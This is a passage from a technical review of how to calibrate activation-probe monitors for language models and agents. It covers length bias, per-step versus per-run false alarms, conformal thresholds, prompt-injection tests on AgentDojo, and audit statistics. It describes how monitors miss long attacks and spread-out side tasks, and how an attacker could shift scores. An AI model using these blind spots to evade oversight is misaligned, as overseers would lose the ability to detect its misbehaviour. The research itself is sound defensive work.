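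Training on long prompts also worked, cutting the attention probe's missed long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. This shows that attention weighting can find a short request in a very long prompt if the probe is trained on long prompts. But this training cost 22 times as much. The activations for the long prompts did not fit in the accelerator chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. The selected probe had a similar overall test error, 2.64% against 2.38%, without that expense.

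The weighted error can hide a failure on long prompts. The linear mean probe missed 99% of long attacks but had a test error of only 6.18%. The variant that caught all of them but flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts had an error of 21.93%. Missing every long attack adds less than four percentage points to the weighted error. The published test errors match a weight of 2 for missed attacks rather than the stated 5, which makes that addition even smaller.

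A further comparison suggests that the threshold caused most of the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues repeated the selection with a weight of 1 for missed attacks, which favours higher thresholds. The variant with 43.97% false alarms then flagged only 3.82% of harmless long prompts and missed 2.16% of long attacks, so its scores separated the two groups fairly well. But it also missed 24% of short attacks, up from 8%, so a single threshold couldn't suit both lengths. The new weighting may also have selected a different one of the 100 training runs for this design, so the threshold may not explain the whole change.

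### Thresholds for each length band

The most direct remedy is to group harmless calibration responses into length bands and set a separate threshold for each. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) does this for detectors of AI-written text, with bands of equal width. Janga and Zhan set separate thresholds at six lengths from 10 to 200 tokens. Averaged over 300 random splits of their data, the FPR was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length, against a target of 5%.

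Within a wide length band, the false positive rate still varies with length. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all lengths from 10 to 100 tokens, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of human-written passages at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100. The formulas for the maximum and the mean both depend on the ratio of two lengths, not their difference, so bands such as 100 to 200 and 200 to 400 tokens should work better than bands of equal width.

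Narrow bands require more data because each band needs at least 99 harmless examples to set a threshold for a 1% FPR. Even then, the threshold is very uncertain. In Janga and Zhan's simulations, the true FPR was between 0.02% and 3.71% in 95% of trials with 100 examples, and between 0.52% and 1.78% with 1,000. Kramár and colleagues had about 1,000 harmless long prompts in total, and each one can require processing close to a million tokens.

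Setting the threshold by length doesn't correct for differences in subject or style. With one threshold for all 50-token passages and a target FPR of 5%, Janga and Zhan's log-likelihood detector flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages. The average was on target, but encyclopedia writers would face far more false accusations than journalists.

A new threshold cannot make up for missing evidence. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained classifiers to recognise AI-written Kazakh. One had an AUC of 0.998, but at its default threshold it flagged 7.6% of human-written passages, and 24.4% when the passages were cut to their first 50 words. Ozaman attributes this partly to the training data, in which AI-written texts were shorter, so the classifier learned to treat shortness as evidence of AI authorship.

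Ozaman then trained a version on human texts cut to more similar lengths and gave it a separate threshold for short texts. The new threshold lowered the FPR on 50-word excerpts from 3.6% to 1.3%, but it also lowered the TPR from 94% to 67%. Janga and Zhan propose giving no verdict at lengths where the estimated TPR is below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens qualified. A safety monitor would still need a rule for handling responses without a verdict.

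### Turning scores into percentiles

Instead of keeping a list of thresholds, a user can convert each score into a percentile for its length. If the calibration set has M harmless responses in the same band, and K of them score at least as high as the new response, then

p = (1 + K)/(M + 1)

A low p means the response is suspicious. If four of 999 calibration responses score at least as high, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and a user who accepts a 1% false positive rate (FPR) would flag the response. Using p gives the same verdicts as setting a threshold for each length band, but it puts responses of all lengths on one scale, so researchers can combine them in a single ROC curve. With M calibration responses, the smallest possible p is 1/(M + 1), so small calibration sets cannot support very low FPRs.

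When length bands have sharp boundaries, one extra token may change the verdict. A user could instead compare each response with the calibration responses closest to it in length. Janga and Zhan mention this option but did not test it, and they note that their proof of the FPR guarantee does not cover it.

Both methods require the final length, which isn't yet available to a monitor that can stop a model mid-answer. Statisticians who look for sudden changes in a stream of data face the same problem. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) uses simulations to set a cutoff for a monitoring period of fixed length, and longer periods need a stricter cutoff. *gridcp* (2026), a software package for the same task, generally guarantees its false-alarm rate only over the stream length used in calibration.

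A user could set the cutoff for the longest response the system allows, but that cutoff is too strict for short ones. In the running example, using the 50,000-token cutoff of 5.07 on 500-token responses would lower the maximum rule's TPR from 95% to about 54%. The user could also raise the cutoff gradually as the response grows, provided they calibrate the whole schedule together and not each length separately.

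### Length-matched tests

Length-specific thresholds control false alarms, but they don't show whether a probe's AUC comes from length. A researcher can check this by comparing bad and harmless examples of similar length. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) did this with a score for unusual texts, computed from a small language model's activations. The AUC fell from 0.836 to 0.455 on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam.

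Matching texts by length changes which examples are in the test, and this change may itself lower AUC. If most long texts in a dataset are bad and most short ones are harmless, matching keeps only the unusual cases where the lengths overlap. These may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to length.

Another option is to pad the shorter texts. *Rift* (2026) added neutral filler to honest prompts until they were as long as prompts that told a model to lie. Its measure of deception, which depends on how varied the activations are, still separated all 20 pairs. Padding keeps every example in the test, but the filler changes the activations. The sample was also very small, at 20 facts about geography.

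Researchers can also report the AUC for each length band. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.955 to 0.980 in four bands with equal numbers of examples. For the longest tenth of its outputs, the AUC was 0.865, plus or minus about 0.08 because there were only 31 examples. Long outputs are often where a probe is most likely to fail and where there is the least test data.

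### Length-only baselines

A length-only baseline is a classifier whose only input is the number of tokens. It takes almost no compute and can be surprisingly strong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways of detecting false answers to factual questions. On answers from Mistral-7B, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUC of 0.713, compared with 0.694 for EigenScore, a method that uses the model's activations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.89.

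*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) compares a probe with a baseline that uses only task length. The probe reads the last token of a programming task and predicts whether the model's code will be correct. On 444 tasks, the probe had an AUC of 0.881 and the baseline had 0.657. Di Cicco then removed the linear effect of length from every activation value and retrained the probe, which gave an AUC of 0.842. Length therefore explains only a small part of this probe's performance.

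*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports a similar check on a probe for unsound research methods, in which the probe's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79. A baseline that used only text length had an AUC of 0.81 overall, but its AUC ranged from 0.49 in one subject area to 0.94 in another because the texts came from templates of different lengths.

Removing the effect of length can also raise an AUC. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), doing so raised one probe's AUC from 0.466 to 0.510, although both figures are close to chance.

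Subtracting a linear effect of length is not enough for some aggregation rules. The typical maximum of normally distributed scores rises by roughly the same amount each time the length grows tenfold, so a straight line in the number of tokens fits it badly. With the mean, length may change only the spread of the scores, which leaves no trend to subtract. In the earlier example with 100-token bad responses and 400-token harmless ones, subtracting a linear effect would leave the useless probe's TPR at 12%. Using percentiles within length bands would correct for both effects, but only if each band has enough harmless responses.

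A strong length-only baseline does not always mean the probe is flawed. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* argues that length is legitimate evidence when the method has not been told in advance which model writes longer answers. Agents that hide a side task may also produce longer runs because they do more work. But anyone relying on this pattern needs to check that it holds for the responses being monitored, since a model or an attacker can easily change the length of a text without changing what it does.

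## Transcripts with many chances to raise an alarm

A monitor that can interrupt an agent's run has to score each step as it happens. Every step is another chance for a false alarm, just as every token is under the maximum rule. Over many steps, a monitor with a low false positive rate per step may therefore interrupt a large share of harmless runs.

### The any-alarm rule

Under the any-alarm rule, the user flags a transcript if at least one of its steps scores above the threshold. This is the same as comparing the highest step score with the threshold. If each of a harmless transcript's n steps exceeds the threshold with probability p and the steps are independent, false alarms compound as they do for tokens:

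transcript FPR = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| FPR per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Gao gives the figures for 5%, where ten chances are enough to flag 40.1% of harmless transcripts.

Real steps are rarely independent. Without that assumption, the transcript FPR can lie anywhere between two limits:

p ≤ transcript FPR ≤ the smaller of 1 and np

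If a transcript has n steps, each with a false positive rate (FPR) of p, and is flagged when any step raises an alarm, then the transcript-level FPR is between p and np. It is at least p because one step's alarm is enough to flag the transcript. It is at most np because harmless transcripts have np false alarms on average, and each flagged transcript has at least one. The FPR equals p if a transcript's steps always raise alarms together, and np if no transcript has more than one alarm.

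Zhang and colleagues report FPR per turn but TPR per run, so these limits help in interpreting their results. The table applies the limits to a harmless run of 16 turns, the average length in the benchmark.

| FPR per turn | Runs with false claims caught | Harmless runs flagged if turns are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 15% | 1% to 16% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 28% | 2% to 32% |
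| 5% | 37 of 37 | 56% | 5% to 80% |

The threshold that catches every false claim could thus flag more than half of the harmless runs. However, the average of 16 turns is across nine models, and the probe's test used only Gemini runs, which may have been shorter.

Zhang and colleagues also combined three probes, for false claims, concealment and evasive wording, and flagged a run if any of them crossed its threshold. At a false positive rate of 5% per turn, the combination caught 29 of 39 deceptive runs, while the probe for false claims alone had caught 37. Adding probes can't reduce detections if the thresholds stay the same, so the combined probes must have had stricter thresholds, presumably to keep their combined false positive rate at 5%.

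Hollinsworth and colleagues also measure the false positive rate per step. In their tests on agents with hidden side tasks, they set each threshold so that 1% of the harmless test steps exceeded it. At that rate, an honest run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of a false alarm if steps were independent, and up to a 50% chance if they were not. The researchers acknowledge that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

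A misbehaving agent also gives a monitor several chances to catch it. If a probe catches a third of the steps in a side task, and the steps are independent, it catches 87% of side tasks with five steps. But a TPR for whole transcripts can also count false alarms on honest steps as detections. With a step FPR of 1%, an agent that works honestly for 30 steps has a 26% chance of triggering an alarm before it starts its side task.

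### What step-level data leave out

Each row of this table describes a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless runs of ten steps each. Every set has 500 false alarms among its 10,000 steps, so the step-level false positive rate (FPR) is always 5%.

| Where the 500 false alarms occur | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|
| In all ten steps of 50 runs | 5% |
| In about half of the steps of 100 runs on one difficult subject | about 10% |
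| Independently of one another | about 40% |
| In one step each of 500 runs | 50% |

All four rows could contain the same 10,000 scores, and so have the same step-level ROC curve and AUC. They differ only in which steps belong to the same run. Collecting more steps makes the estimate of 5% more precise but does not narrow the 5%–50% range, as Gao points out. A researcher needs to know which run each step came from and count flagged runs directly.

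### Calibrating on whole transcripts

The same reasoning applies when a user sets the threshold. Gao's procedure treats each harmless transcript, or other unit, as a single observation:

1. Collect m independent harmless units that had no part in training the probe.
2. Score every step and keep only the highest score in each unit.
3. Sort these m maxima from highest to lowest, choose a rank r, and use the r-th highest as the threshold.
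4. Flag a new unit only if its highest score is strictly above the threshold.

The user picks the largest r for which the 95th percentile of the future FPR is within the false-alarm budget. If the scores are continuous, the share of all harmless units that would score above any one calibration maximum is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The future FPR at the r-th highest maximum is therefore the r-th smallest of m such random numbers, which follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution with a mean of r/(m + 1).

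With 100 harmless units, the 95th percentile of the FPR is 4.7% if the threshold is the second-highest maximum and 6.2% if it is the third-highest. A user who wants to be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5% therefore has to choose the second-highest, which gives an FPR of only about 2% on average. This usually catches fewer bad units than a threshold with an average FPR of 5% would.

The strictest finite threshold is the highest maximum, with r = 1. Its FPR exceeds the budget α only if all m calibration units happen to fall in the lower-scoring 1 − α of harmless units, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. For a 5% budget and 95% confidence, the user needs

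0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.95 = 58.4

The minimum is therefore 59 independent harmless units. The same calculation gives 29 for a 10% budget, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues had 295 runs without false claims, four too few for a 1% budget per run even if they had used them all for calibration.

These minimums count only independent units. Ten attempts at the same task count as fewer than ten units if the task itself tends to raise the scores. The calibration runs also have to resemble the runs the probe will monitor, including in length. They have to be complete, because if another monitor stopped a run early, its highest score may be too low.

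Step 4 requires a score strictly above the threshold because many units may share the same score. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor that warns of agent failures during a run, reports that the software compared scores at too low a precision, so runs that tied with the threshold raised alarms. This inflated both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate in several tests.

After the correction, 25 of 48 trained versions of the monitor raised no alarm on any test run at a 10% budget. Too many successful calibration runs had reached the monitor's highest risk level, so any permitted threshold had to exclude that level. If successful runs do reach the highest level that often, more calibration runs would not fix this, and the monitor would need to make finer distinctions within that level.

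### Gao's four settings

Gao tested monitors in four settings, using the procedure above to fix thresholds before looking at test scores. Two settings reused data and results that researchers had already inspected: the high-stakes conversations of McKenzie and colleagues, and a collection of requests that Llama-3.2-3B either answers or refuses. The other two were new tests on agents running on Qwen2.5-7B, with the design fixed in advance.

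One of the new tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a tool's output to try to make an agent follow them. The monitor read the agent's activations just after the planted text arrived, before the agent acted on it, and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The other test used ST-WebAgentBench, where agents operate a program for managing customer records, and the monitor predicted whether they would fail.

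The table shows monitors that combine activations with information visible outside the model. FPR and TPR are the rates on the test data.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUC | 5% budget: FPR and TPR | 10% budget: FPR and TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
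| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

Gao had required a TPR of at least 80% at both budgets, and none of the monitors met that requirement. Gao chose the 80% threshold for the project, and a user who passes flagged prompts to a second monitor might accept less.

Activations improved detection in the first two settings. At the 5% budget, adding them to a classifier that used only the words of a prompt raised the TPR for high-stakes prompts from 38% to 64%. For refusals, the baseline classifier also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adding activations raised the TPR from 61% to 72%. About a fifth of the refusal test requests also appeared in the training data, but the gain was still eight percentage points when those requests were excluded.

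At the 10% budget, the gains were eight points for high-stakes prompts and four for refusals, and the 95% interval for the high-stakes gain included zero. Both comparisons show that adding activations improved those particular classifiers. A stronger classifier that read the same text might have matched these results without activations, since the activations are computed entirely from that text.

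### Too few units to set a threshold

In ST-WebAgentBench, a monitor using only activations had an AUC of 0.874. The test produced 2,237 scored steps from 173 runs, but Gao counted task types rather than steps or runs, because runs of the same type are not independent. The calibration set had only 23 harmless types, fewer than the minimum of 29 for a 10% budget or 59 for a 5% budget.

The procedure therefore set an infinite threshold and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than an FPR of 0%, which would have been technically correct, but only because the monitor was effectively off.

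Even when a calibration set is large enough to allow a threshold, its small size can reduce detection. With 69 harmless units for high-stakes prompts and a 5% budget, the user had to set the threshold at the highest calibration score, which gives an expected FPR of 1.4%. The test FPR was 0.7%. With more harmless units, the threshold could have been lower and the TPR higher than 64%, so a shortage of harmless data may explain some of the missed prompts.

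### Bad cases that score too low

The refusal setting had 372 harmless units, so more calibration data would have helped its monitors much less. When Gao replaced the certified 5% threshold with a nominal one that has no safety margin, the activation-only monitor's TPR rose from 72% to 75%. Most of the refusals missed at the certified threshold scored below the top 5% of harmless requests. Catching them without flagging more than 5% of harmless requests would require a better probe or a better aggregation rule.

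The problem was worse on AgentDojo, the source of the earlier example of a monitor with an AUC of 0.922 and no detections at the 5% budget. That monitor averaged activations. Of two other monitors that used activations, one caught one of the 38 positive cases and the other caught two.

The AUC of 0.922 compares single attempts, while the 38 positives are cases, each with up to ten attempts at the same task. The two other monitors had AUCs of about 0.80 on cases. The gap between 0.922 and zero detections may therefore come partly from the change of unit, and not only from the fact that AUC summarizes the whole ROC curve while the detections reflect its left end. The test also had slightly fewer positive cases than Gao had planned. Catching 2 of 38 is compatible with a TPR between about 1% and 18%, which is too wide a range for a close estimate but low enough to rule out a good monitor at that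 threshold.

### A shift between calibration and use

At the 10% budget, the AgentDojo thresholds failed in the opposite direction by flagging too many harmless cases. The monitor that read the last token's activation flagged 14 of 75 (18.7%), and the text classifier and the combined monitor each flagged 15 (20.0%).

There were enough calibration units to put a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the false positive rate. If calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the threshold should have produced about four false alarms among 75 cases. Gao calculates that the chance of 14 or more would have been about 0.17%. The harmless test cases therefore probably differed from the calibration cases, even though the software, model and thresholds had not changed.

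The difference may be due to the calibration and test sets containing different user tasks. False alarms can also affect mainly one type of user. At the 5% budget, both of the text classifier's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the FPR was 14.3%, compared with 2.7% overall. There are too few cases to set a reliable threshold for each program.

To solve this problem, the user needs calibration data from the tasks the agent will perform, and has to check the rate again when those tasks change. More harmless units from the same source would not solve it, and a better probe might not either.

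### Ten attempts as one unit

AgentDojo also shows how much the definition of a unit affects the results. Gao ran each case ten times with different random seeds. A case counted as a false alarm if any harmless attempt crossed the threshold, and as a detection if any attempt that carried out the attacker's goal crossed it. Of the 82 cases, 31 contained both kinds of attempt, so they could count as both a false alarm and a detection. The false-alarm and detection rates therefore differ from an ordinary FPR and TPR, where each unit is either good or bad.

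Gao then repeated the analysis with fewer attempts per case and a new threshold each time. At a 5% budget, the text classifier caught 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case, 6 of 31 with three, and 2 of 38 with ten. When Gao tried each of the ten seeds separately, only four left enough harmless calibration cases to set a 5% threshold. At a 10% budget, the text classifier's TPR ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the seed.

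Ten attempts is a reasonable unit for a system that retries tasks, but not for an agent that gets one attempt. It also doesn't suit a monitor that stops the task at the first alarm, because the later attempts would never happen. Each of these uses would need its own calibration.

Both new tests also used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered only one kind of attack. Gao did not choose the four settings at random, so they show what can go wrong but cannot be used to estimate how often activation monitors fail.

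### Training for the useful part of the curve

The AUC averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates (FPRs), including those no user would accept. Partial AUC covers only the part of the ROC curve up to a chosen FPR, so it compares bad units only with the highest-scoring harmless ones.

The three invented probes from the worked ROC example all had an AUC of 0.83 on four deceptive and six harmless responses. A partial AUC over the first sixth of the FPR range compares the deceptive responses with only the highest-scoring harmless one. On this measure the probes score 0.25, 0 and 0.75, the same as their detection rates with no false alarms.

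A developer can also train a probe to maximise the partial AUC. Gao tried this on the refusal data, using the highest score in each unit and an FPR range from 0 to 10%.

| Refusal monitor | AUC | FPR at the 10% budget | TPR at the 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.934 | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| Partial AUC up to 10% | 0.918 | 6.7% | 81.1% |

The new monitor had a lower AUC but caught more refusals with fewer false alarms, so choosing by AUC would have meant picking the worse monitor for this budget.

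However, Gao had already seen the test results before trying this, so the gain may be partly due to chance. A separate attempt to optimise for the 5% budget lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Partial AUC uses fewer harmless units as the FPR range shrinks, which makes it harder to optimise reliably, but Gao does not establish whether this caused the failure. The experiment is good evidence that choosing a monitor by AUC can lead to the wrong choice, but weak evidence that training on partial AUC generally produces a better monitor.

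### Guarantees on average

A user with only 23 harmless units can still set a threshold for a 5% budget by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps the expected value of an error measure within a chosen limit.

For the any-alarm rule, the argument is short. Add the highest score of a new harmless transcript to the n calibration maxima. If all the transcripts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one is among the r highest of the n + 1 with probability r/(n + 1), leaving ties aside. It exceeds the r-th highest calibration score only if it is among those r, so

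average FPR ≤ r/(n + 1)

With r = 1, a 5% budget requires n + 1 to be at least 20, so 19 harmless transcripts are enough instead of 59. The calculation is the same for percentiles within a length band.

The average is over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn, so the FPR for the set actually drawn may be higher. With 19 calibration transcripts, there is a 38% chance that it exceeds 5% and a 14% chance that it exceeds 10%. The table compares the two guarantees for a 5% budget.

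| Harmless units | Rank for the average guarantee | Average FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 5% | Rank for 95% confidence | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 1 | 4.2% | 31% | none | none |
| 59 | 3 | 5.0% | 43% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 44% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 372 | 18 | 4.8% | about 41% | 12 | 3.2% |

More data does not make the average guarantee much less likely to exceed the budget, because the method uses the extra data to set the threshold closer to the budget. But it does reduce the size of the excess. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of the growth that the classifier misses. Over 1,000 random splits with 1,000 calibration images each, the missed share averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

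A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a user who sets many thresholds for similar monitors, but someone who sets one threshold and keeps it for a year probably wants the stronger guarantee.

Conformal risk control also works for other bounded error measures, provided they only move in one direction as the threshold changes. The transcript FPR meets this condition because raising the threshold can never create a false alarm. The share of flags that are wrong can rise as well as fall, because a higher threshold can remove correct flags faster than false ones. For such measures, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

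### What the guarantees assume

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that use tools. Its guarantee requires complete runs to be exchangeable with future ones, but it allows steps within a run to depend on earlier steps, as an agent's actions almost always do.

Gao's stronger guarantee requires the calibration runs and the future run to be independent draws from the same distribution, not just exchangeable. Neither guarantee holds under a shift like the one in AgentDojo, and an attacker who learns how the monitor works could cause such a shift deliberately.

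Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compared both types of guarantee, flagging a sequence if any step crossed the threshold. For the stronger type, they used a different statistical bound from Gao's. Their scores came mainly from separate models that read the text, not from probes. In one test, a model that checks mathematical reasoning scored each step of a solution. In another, the safety classifier Llama Guard scored each turn of conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers.

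Both methods kept false alarms within their guarantees. The method with the average guarantee caught more incorrect solutions, as expected, because its threshold is less strict. The simple thresholds also raised alarms earlier than a more complex method that models the scores at every step. On the mathematics problems, the simple thresholds flagged incorrect solutions after about half of the steps.

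Detection depended much more on the quality of the scores. Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the harmful conversations at any allowed false-alarm rate, while a classifier trained to find harmful tokens caught nearly all the harmful responses in a different dataset. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the mathematics checker with a score that takes almost no computation, the lowest probability that the writing model gave to any token in a step. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this reduced detection from over 90% to about 50%, so a guarantee on false alarms does not guarantee how many bad transcripts the monitor will catch.

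### Different thresholds for different steps

Schirmer and colleagues list using a single threshold for every step as a limitation, because scores may change systematically during a run. If harmless agents tend to score high when they write their final report, those reports will determine the threshold for the whole run, and the monitor may miss misbehaviour at earlier steps where scores are usually low.

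*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares three ways to calibrate an alarm on a score that changes over time. The aim is to stop an image generator, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps, early if the picture is going to copy a training image. The first method checks the score at only one fixed step. The second, a Bonferroni correction, gives each of T steps its own threshold and an equal share, α/T, of the false-alarm budget. The third calibrates on the highest score in each run, as Gao does.

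The Bonferroni correction works however the steps depend on each other, but it needs much more data. With a 5% budget for a run of 16 steps, each step gets 0.31%. Even the average guarantee then requires 319 harmless runs instead of 19. If all the steps tend to raise alarms together, the FPR for the whole run will also be far below 5%, and the monitor will miss bad runs it could have caught. An option that needs less data is to convert each score into a percentile for its step, using one set of harmless runs, and then calibrate on the highest percentile in each run of a second set.

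The any-alarm rule also ignores steps that are only slightly suspicious, however many there are. *ToolChain-CRC* instead combines the estimated risks of all steps with a formula known as noisy-or:

transcript risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the risks of the individual steps. Ten steps with a risk of 0.1 each give a transcript risk of 0.65, while one step with a risk of 0.6 and nine with none give 0.6. The any-alarm rule would rank the second run as riskier. Noisy-or is better suited to misbehaviour that an agent spreads over many small steps, but the calculated risk of harmless runs also rises with their length, so the user again has to calibrate on whole runs of realistic length.

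## Turning many transcripts into a verdict on a model

Calibrating on whole transcripts limits how often a monitor wrongly flags a harmless run. But an auditor judging a model considers thousands of runs at once, and even a good monitor will flag some runs of a harmless model. Whether flags count against a model depends on how many a harmless model would produce and on what the auditor wants to claim.

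### Four claims about a model

| Claim | Statistic that supports it |
|---|---|
| The model did this at least once | A confirmed case |
| The model does this more often than a stated rate | The flag rate, corrected for the probe's errors |
| The model does this more than a reference model | The shift in scores or flag rates between the two |
| The model would do this under conditions nobody has tested | An upper percentile of the risk, extrapolated |

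Anthropic publishes evidence for the first kind of claim on its Alignment Science blog. Its researchers invent and simulate deployments in which an agent's failure could do harm, read the transcripts, and present the compelling ones as case studies. One such transcript establishes that the model did something, but it is little evidence of how often the model does it, because the researchers looked for failures rather than sampling from ordinary use.

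A claim about a misbehaviour rate needs to specify which transcripts it covers as well as which model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), a study of ChatGPT traffic, gives an example in which the rate varied substantially within a single model's deployment. A claim that a model misbehaves in more than 1 in 1,000 transcripts can therefore stop being true from one month to the next.

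### The expected flag rate

Let π be the misbehaviour rate, and let TPR and FPR be the probe's rates per transcript. The probe flags a share TPR of the bad transcripts and a share FPR of the harmless ones, so

flag rate = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR = FPR + π × (TPR − FPR)

If a probe has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1%, and a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 transcripts, then 10 of 10,000 transcripts are bad and the probe flags about 9.5 of them. It also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The expected flag rate is 1.094%, compared with 1% for a model that never misbehaves, so the signal is a difference of 0.094 percentage points.

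Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the misbehaviour rate:

π = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct surveys for imperfect tests. With 109 flags in 10,000 transcripts, the estimate is 0.096%, close to the true rate, but with 99 flags, which could easily occur by chance, it is negative. If the true FPR were 1.1% and the auditor assumed 1%, the estimate would be about 0.11 percentage points too high, an error larger than the misbehaviour rate itself.

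Errors in the TPR matter more when the flag rate is high. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect in agents that handle transactions. With a TPR that low, a flag rate of 10% could mean that 29% to 56% of turns are defective, depending on the FPR. The paper presents this range only as an illustration, because the formula requires all of its terms to use the same unit, and the paper's TPR counts kinds of defect while the flag rate counts turns.

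### Why a single flag proves nothing

The simplest verdict rule fails a model if the probe flags any of its transcripts. False alarms then compound over transcripts, as they do over steps under the any-alarm rule. If a clean model's n transcripts are independent, it passes with probability (1 − FPR)ⁿ. With an FPR of 1%, that probability is 0.7% for 500 transcripts and practically zero for 10,000.

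Vets have the same problem when they test a herd. *Successful Application of the Gamma-Interferon Assay in a Bovine Tuberculosis Eradication Program* uses this formula for French bullfighting herds, which averaged 76 animals. A test with an FPR of 1% per animal would wrongly classify 53% of healthy herds of that size as infected. Vets can instead require several positive animals before calling a herd infected. *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies* shows that as the required number rises, the test clears more healthy herds but misses more infected ones.

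In the example audit, a clean model produces 100 flags on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. An auditor who fails models with 117 or more flags wrongly fails about 5% of clean ones. But the model that misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 transcripts averages 109 flags, so the auditor catches it about a quarter of the time.

### How many transcripts an audit needs

Suppose the auditor knows the clean FPR exactly. The flag rate of n transcripts has a standard error of √(FPR × (1 − FPR)/n). For a 5% chance of failing a clean model, the limit has to be 1.645 standard errors above the clean rate. For a 90% chance of catching the bad model, its expected flag rate has to be another 1.282 standard errors above the limit. The signal must therefore equal 2.93 standard errors, which gives

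n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) ÷ signal²

With an FPR of 0.01 and a signal of 0.00094, n is about 96,000. Allowing for the bad model's slightly noisier flag rate raises it to about 100,000. At n = 96,000, a clean model averages 960 flags and the bad one 1,050.

If the auditor has to estimate the clean rate from a reference model, both flag rates are noisy, and the auditor needs about 192,000 transcripts from each model. Halving the misbehaviour rate quadruples these numbers, because the number of transcripts needed is inversely proportional to the square of the signal.

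Counting flags discards the exact scores. An auditor could instead compare the two models' average transcript scores. Which method works better depends on how the misbehaviour affects the scores. The table assumes that transcript scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and that the auditor knows the clean model's flag rate and average score exactly. In the first column, 1 transcript in 1,000 scores 3.97 higher, which gives a TPR of 95% at an FPR of 1%. In the second, every transcript scores 0.1 higher.

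| | Rare, large rise | Slight rise everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts needed, counting flags | 96,000 | 9,400 |
| Transcripts needed, averaging scores | 543,000 | 860 |

Averaging the transcript scores works better for a model that misbehaves slightly in every transcript, while the flag rate works better for one that rarely misbehaves. The same tradeoff applies to the mean and the maximum over tokens.

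### When clean models have different false positive rates

All these sample sizes assume that every clean model has the same FPR. But one model may write more about deception, produce longer answers or have slightly different activations, and the probe will flag it more often even if it never misbehaves.

Suppose the FPR of clean models has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The variance of a clean model's flag rate is then

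FPR × (1 − FPR)/n + 0.002²

More transcripts shrink the first term but not the second. The two are equal at about 2,500 transcripts, so beyond that most of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. The signal of 0.094 points is less than half the standard deviation of those differences.

An auditor who ignores the second term will do worse as the audit grows. The table shows the results when the auditor assumes every clean model has an FPR of exactly 1% and sets the limit for a 5% error rate.

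| Transcripts | Clean models that fail | Models with misbehaviour in 1 of 1,000 that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 23% | 38% |
| 96,000 | 40% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 47% | 65% |
| No limit | 50% | 68% |

With unlimited data, the auditor measures each model's flag rate perfectly and fails every model above 1%, which is half of the clean ones.

If the auditor instead sets the limit high enough to fail only 5% of clean models, the audit catches 11% of the bad models with 10,000 transcripts and 12% with an unlimited number. The audit would catch 90% of the bad models if their misbehaviour rate were about 6 in 1,000.

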